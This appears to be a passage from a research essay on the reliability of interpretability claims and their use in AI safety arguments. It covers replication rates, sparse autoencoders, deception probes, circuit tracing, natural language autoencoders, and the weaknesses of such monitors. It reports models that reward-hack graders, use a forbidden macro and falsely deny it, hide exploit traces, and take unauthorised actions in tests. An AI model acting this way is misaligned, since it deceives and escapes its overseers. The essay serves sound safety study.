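Large replication projects in other fields reduce this problem by choosing studies according to a rule, which was not done for the eighteen claims here. An economics project replicated all 18 papers that two leading journals published from 2011 to 2014 on laboratory experiments of one design. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) lists this as a strength. A large psychology project published in 2015 used the last experiment in each article, a rule that *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) treats as effectively random.

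The verdicts are also less independent than the formula requires. Most concern BERT or GPT-2, and many rest on the same few methods. If the eighteen verdicts carry only as much information as nine independent ones, the strict estimate barely changes, to 0.36, but its range widens to 0.12–0.65. The claims about grammatical heads and separators also come from one paper, and the two about induction heads come from another. Giving each source equal weight lowers the strict count to 4.5 of 16, or 28%.

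Readers have also often overstated careful claims. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence about large models as only "medium", Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. Judged against those statements, the three claims would arguably have held. The strict count would then be 9 of 18, an estimate of 0.50.

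Authors are partly responsible for this. The audit by Joshi and colleagues found overly strong wording in 53.3% of claims in abstracts and 52.9% of claims elsewhere in the papers, so the need to be brief in an abstract doesn't explain it. The rate was highest for papers on circuits (64%) and lowest for applied work (35%). Language models did most of the coding, and their ratings of how strong each claim was agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating these rates as a measure of how many findings are wrong.

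### Whether the record applies to newer work

There is a good argument that 0.35 is too pessimistic for research done today, because researchers now know about control baselines and interventions, and all three failed claims started without an intervention. Retesting is also getting easier. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reran experiments from 16 existing papers, though the reported scores measure how reliably the system works, not whether the papers' claims hold. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades for claims and an automated checklist for circuits, which could make verdicts depend less on one reader's judgement.

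Some newer tools also recover older results. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a newer method to a circuit that researchers had described in 2023, which GPT-2 small uses to compare numbers. The method found relevant features, though its account differed somewhat from the original. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to studies in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components performing them changed. If so, claims about steps may last longer than claims about particular heads, and the record of early findings, which is full of named heads and layers, would be a poor guide to how well claims about steps hold up.

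A counterargument is that better tools have not stopped the old mistakes. Hu and colleagues trace the same sequence in neuroscience and in research on image networks, where scientists found neurons that seemed to represent something and only later asked whether the system relied on them. In image networks, neurons that respond to one class of picture looked promising for interpretation but turned out to be a side effect of training, according to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

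Sparse autoencoders, a much newer tool, have similar problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features stay the same when only the random seed changes. Common, clear features are fairly stable, but rare ones are not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found seemingly meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

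Circuits from newer search methods can be fragile too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as indirect-object prompts with different numbers of people. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. When each circuit failed on the other's variant, their overlap was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 when both worked. Two circuits that don't transfer can therefore overlap almost as much as two that do.

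Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. None of the ten papers they examined has a section for these assumptions. Eight wholly or partly substitute a score, such as faithfulness, for the missing argument. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and say the sample can't show how common the problem is. A second check of 30 papers found no such section either, but the coders worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the full papers.

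When research takes less effort to produce, there can also be more errors to catch. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated interpretability work, including reports by AI agents. It found missing code and results that changed on rerunning, such as a correlation that went from 0.66 to 0.72. One report on the indirect-object task said the evidence strongly supported its circuit, even though the circuit had scored −4.2%.

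*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concludes that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the whole approach rests on a flawed assumption. The eighteen claims don't support so broad a conclusion. Even if half of the mechanism claims that survived or were narrowed were wrong, there would still be real findings about induction heads and separators.

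The inference researchers draw with a tool seems to matter more than the tool's age. Labeling a sparse autoencoder feature by the examples that activate it most strongly repeats the inference that failed for BERT's neurons, and researchers who do it should expect similar trouble. A claim that comes with a control baseline, an intervention and results from several models should get a higher starting estimate than 0.35. We can't tell from the early record how much higher, because so few of its claims started out with that evidence.

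### Replication rates in other fields

The newest large comparison comes from SCORE, a programme that tested the credibility of social and behavioural research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the original direction, 55.1% of the claims replicated, or 49.3% when each paper counted equally. A further 9.7% of papers gave significant results with an opposing pattern, and 40.4% showed no significant effect. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

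SCORE also covered two easier tests, one repeating the original analysis on the original data and the other applying different reasonable analyses to the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises both. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*.

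| Test | Research tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 social and behavioural science papers | 74% gave at least roughly the same result |
| Same data, same analysis | economics and political science | over 85% of claims reproduced |
| Same data, other analyses | 100 social and behavioural science papers | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion |
| Same data, other analyses | economics and political science | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
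| New data | 164 social and behavioural science papers | 49% replicated |

The strict rate of 33% for the eighteen interpretability claims is below all of these, and the lenient rate of 83% is above most of them. The choice of standard also matters a great deal in the social sciences, where Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The comparison is loose, partly because SCORE drew its papers at random, although practical limits then affected which ones researchers could test. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The sources of error also differ. A survey or an experiment on people can go wrong because of who happened to take part, while anyone can run GPT-2 on the same prompts and get the same hidden states. Vu and Faridani attribute low replicability mainly to a form of estimation error, in which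 studies are too small to detect their effects reliably. Estimation error was the main problem for only one of the twelve interpretability claims.

The biggest difference is what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues asked whether a result appears again in new data, and they note that a result that replicates can still be misinterpreted. That is roughly what happened to many of the narrowed claims here. For example, the experimental results behind BERT's supposed pipeline held up when Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the analysis, so that claim might well have counted as a success by SCORE's standard. If replicators had also judged the social science papers' interpretations, the rate would presumably have been lower than 49%.

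## How current safety claims fare under the same tests

AI developers now use interpretability as evidence when they argue that a model is safe enough to release. Most of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, probes for deception, circuit tracing, and systems that translate hidden states into English. The models are far larger than BERT and GPT-2, but researchers can still apply the tests used on the early findings, such as checking what score a random network gets or whether an intervention has the predicted effect.

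### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state x by adding up learned directions:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds, and w, b and c are learned numbers. An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, but training keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Researchers label the features with concepts such as "deception" or "French text". Each label is a location claim because it assigns a concept to one named unit. A developer who adds that the model acted on the feature is also making a claim of use.

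Language models do most of the labelling. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label, and another uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active. The label's score measures how accurate those predictions are. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that networks with random weights get similar scores to trained ones. A good score is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found the same problem in BERT, where random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

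The scores can also miss features that mix several concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing neither, so it would usually not show that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

Zhang and Wang also measured how much of the total activation each feature supplies:

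share of feature i = fᵢ / Σ fⱼ

Across hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. The features with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another. Averaging interpretability across features obscures this because it gives rare and dominant features equal weight. In 17 of 18 configurations for GPT-2 small, dominant features had larger shares when the number of active features was more strictly limited, so the limits may concentrate activity in a few features instead of separating concepts more finely.

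Sparse autoencoders have done better in some practical tests than in others. In an auditing exercise from early 2025, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a later comparison of eight techniques found that searching the training data and analysing autoencoder features worked best. The people who ran that comparison already knew the hidden objective, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognise.

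*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a similar audit, carried out by an AI agent. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's motive for adding it. In earlier work with the same target, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the target's own training data and failed with one whose training data left out the key documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search those documents.

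Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks in 2025 and deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders, as *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes. By December the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change.

A label score doesn't show whether a feature appears again with another random seed, whether changing it alters behaviour as the label predicts, or whether it detects the concept better than an ordinary probe. These are the important tests for any feature that matters to a safety argument.

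### Probes for deception

A deception probe relies on the claim that a model's hidden states contain a readable sign that the model is deceiving someone. Using the probe as an alarm also requires the same sign to appear in kinds of deception that were not in the probe's training data, because nobody has labelled examples of the deception they are most worried about.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested three probes introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. The simplest uses the direction given by the difference between the model's hidden states for the answers "Yes" and "No" to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the sign of this direction to fit their results, and it was the opposite of what one would expect. A probe like that may well work on the data used to choose the sign, but there is little reason to expect it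 to work on other data.

The three probes got these scores in the retest, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Role-play | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Yes/No question | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The Yes/No probe had its highest score on the test where the other two had their lowest. The three probes can't all be measuring the same thing, so at least some do not measure deception in general.

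*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* traces the failures to role-play and to accidental patterns in the training data. It proposes a probe trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. Marks and Tegmark had chosen their training statements with a similar aim. But a probe trained this way still detects false statements, and Berger found that a model can mislead without making any.

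A probe's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 honest answers, so fewer than one flagged answer in 100 is deceptive. A useful test would therefore need a large sample of ordinary conversations, including fiction and role-play, and a text-only classifier as a baseline, like the one Garg used for user attributes.

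### Tracing the steps behind one answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how a model reached a particular answer. They build an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature affected other features and the output. The graph is a claim about mechanism, but usually for only one prompt. Any problems with the features carry over to the graph. Its links only estimate what an intervention would do, so researchers still have to run the intervention to check them.

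The best-known example is a 2025 report by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans ahead when it writes a rhyming couplet. If the first line ends in "grab it", the model represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it starts writing that line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same planning in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a tool that turns hidden states into text and text back into hidden states. They took the tool's description of the state at the end of the first line and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted both versions back into lists of numbers, calculated the difference Δ, and added it to the model's hidden state h:

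h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The edit worked about half the time. At strengths of α = 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This result supports the original finding in a second model and with a different method. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Completely replacing the hidden state had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. The evidence is therefore good for Haiku 3.5 and weaker for Opus 4.6.

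A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (background instructions) contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, an edit that named no particular answer, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. But the model's behaviour on this prompt changed with small details of the wording, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

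They also used an attribution graph to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignores a tool. In one test, the right answer to a sum was 491, but a rigged calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active before the model called the tool, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" did. The text descriptions had suggested the same explanation. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods read the same model's hidden states. A stricter test would be to suppress the early answer and check whether the model then reports 492.

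Published examples can't show how often circuit tracing works, because researchers tend to publish the graphs they can understand. To measure this, researchers would have to choose a sample of prompts in advance and count how many of the graphs lead to a correct prediction. Based on the early circuits, they could also test whether a graph explains the model's mistakes as well as its successes, which the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small mostly failed to do. They could then check whether a different graph would pass the same tests.

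### Turning hidden states into text

The tool behind the rhyme experiment is a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to recover the hidden state. Training rewards both for a small error:

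error = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

share explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the share would be 70%. In practice it was 30–40% after a preparatory phase and 60–80% at the end of training.

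In the preparatory phase, the verbaliser learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about. This taught the verbaliser to write readable English, but it also means that its explanations would sound like a model's thoughts even if they were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

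Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that training relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so explanations can't be checked directly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests only whether the explanation contains enough information to identify the hidden state. Suppose the verbaliser always mentions King Jungjong when a passage concerns Korean court officials. The reconstructor can learn to associate that name with the right hidden states and reconstruct them well, even though the passage never mentions the king.

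Explanations can make false claims about the input. One explanation of a passage about Korean history named a source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

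They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations can separate true statements from false ones. The reconstructor served as judge, which should make the test easy, because it was trained with the verbaliser and Denamganaï could compare its output with the real hidden state. The results were very different for two kinds of false alternative:

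| Alternative to the true explanation | Times the true one won |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 320 of 320 |
| Same explanation with one claim made false | 60.2% of 35 comparisons |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row, and the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above that. So the explanations identify the right conversation perfectly but may be almost no help in deciding whether a particular detail is true. The experiment was small and used a single released model. It also treated the tool's explanations as true, although they contain errors, and this may have lowered the score. It tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is planning are harder to test and matter more for safety.

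Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran tests closer to a real audit. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model did better with explanations of a few of its own hidden states than with the original text, so the explanations contained information that the model had picked up but did not report well. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with the text alone, so explanations have less to add in a model like that.

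Bazzani and Mossing's second test was whether an explanation of Qwen's hidden state could show what caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to tell from the explanation whether it had. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They cite another study in which several such tools, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This gap is serious because people who investigate misbehaviour usually want to know what caused it.

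Some scores even fell during later training while reconstruction kept improving, which supports Šekrst and Geld's objection. One partial remedy, adding 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, made the explanations substantially more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training worked less well because the explanations became vague. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging the truth of each claim separately instead of relying on reconstruction.

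Researchers have also found favourable evidence in models trained to keep a secret word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbaliser the difference between the hidden states of such a model and those of the original, which revealed the word for most of the models they tested. The researchers chose the words, so this test has a known right answer. In the audit of the Haiku 3.5 variant, agents with a natural language autoencoder could also identify the hidden motive without training data, which agents with sparse autoencoders could not do. However, the result depended on the layer, as tools trained on a later one mentioned individual quirks but not the motive.

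Developers particularly want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. An error rate of just 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of responses, so this rule needs a baseline. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

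Pushing the hidden states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested made the flags more or less frequent, as expected. Making the test prompts more realistic also tended to reduce the flags. This is good evidence that the measure responds to something real, but it doesn't show the model's actual level of suspicion. In one evaluation, the measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly said it was being tested.

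### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish a system card with the test results for each new model, and some also publish risk reports that argue for a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. Both now use interpretability, mostly to help investigators work out what might be wrong with the model.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for example, Anthropic's researchers investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the model switched languages, as if it had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. This is about the best confirmation such a tool can get, because the faulty data are evidence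 independent of the explanations.

Claims about motives are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The false line is visible in the script, but the explanations are the only evidence for the motive. Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case in which an early version of the same model removed the traces of an exploit it had written, and the explanations presented this as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers also used the tool to find cases where the model seemed to think about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

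Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to explain models completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has instead made its priority work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states directly.

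Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for example, examines the cause of misbehaviour that is already established. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

A risk report has to support the more difficult claim that dangerous misbehaviour is absent. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Only one of its four supporting arguments is the alignment assessment, the kind of investigation in which the team had used natural language autoencoders for Opus 4.6. The others concern earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, and how Anthropic trained the models in question. One limitation the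 report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review relied only on the internal version of the report, so it tested Anthropic's argument but not the interpretability results behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

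Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). As a made-up example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a tool detects misalignment half the time it is there and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm increases the probability to 21%, which is enough to justify an investigation, but finding nothing lowers it only to 2.8%. To support a claim of safety, a developer has to know how often the tool misses real problems, which is hard to measure without confirmed examples of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

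### How much confidence the claims deserve

The starting estimates below come from applying the previous section's formula to the early claims at each level, counting only those that held as stated. The ranges are judgements about how much the later tests should change the estimates.

| Claim | Level | Starting estimate | Range after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparse autoencoder feature represents the concept in its label | location | 0.29 | 0.15–0.30 |
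| A probe detects kinds of deception missing from its training data | presence | 0.40 | 0.10–0.25 |
| An attribution graph gives the main steps behind one answer | mechanism | 0.43 | 0.35–0.60 |
| One specific detail in a text explanation is true of the hidden state | presence | 0.40 | 0.25–0.45 |
| A theme is true if it recurs across tokens and another method supports it | presence | 0.40 | 0.55–0.75 |

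For sparse autoencoders, a high label score doesn't change the estimate, because random networks get similar scores. Unstable features and the problems with dominant features lower the estimate. A feature that passed an intervention test would deserve an estimate above 0.30.

Deception probes drop furthest because they did badly on new kinds of deception, the test that matters for the claim that they detect deception in general. If a general detector would pass this test 80% of the time and a narrow one 40% of the time, failing it lowers the probability that a probe is general from 0.40 to 0.18. The claim that a probe detects the kind of deception it was trained on would deserve a higher range.

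The rhyme experiments justify a modest increase in the estimate for attribution graphs, but the lower end of the range stays below the starting estimate because the share of graphs that fail is unknown. Good reconstruction gives little support to a detail that appears only once in a text explanation. A recurring theme has stronger support if it also passes a check by another method. If true themes pass that check 80% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, passing raises the probability that a theme is true from 0.40 to 0.64.

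These ranges may well be too low. They start from a strict count that treats every narrowed claim as a failure, but investigators can use a tool that is only partly right. For example, the explanations of why Opus 4.6 switched to Russian did not have to be correct in every detail to lead investigators to the faulty data. The tools are also improving quickly. A short period of extra training made text explanations more accurate, and a deception probe with better training data may generalise where older ones failed. The score that random networks can match is only one source of evidence about sparse autoencoders, and the 2025 audit suggests that their features can be useful in practice.

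The ranges could also be too high. Most of the evidence about the largest models comes from the company that built both the models and the tools, and outsiders usually can't rerun the experiments. The published case studies are probably among the clearest, so a typical circuit-tracing graph could be much less accurate than the rhyme example suggests. The starting estimates rest on only three to five early claims per level. Researchers have mostly tested text explanations on facts about the input, or on secrets and motives they had planted themselves, while a safety argument depends on motives that nobody planted. The case for lower numbers is stronger for safety arguments, because an investigator misled by a false explanation can still discover the mistake, but a developer who relies on a clean result may have no reason to look further.
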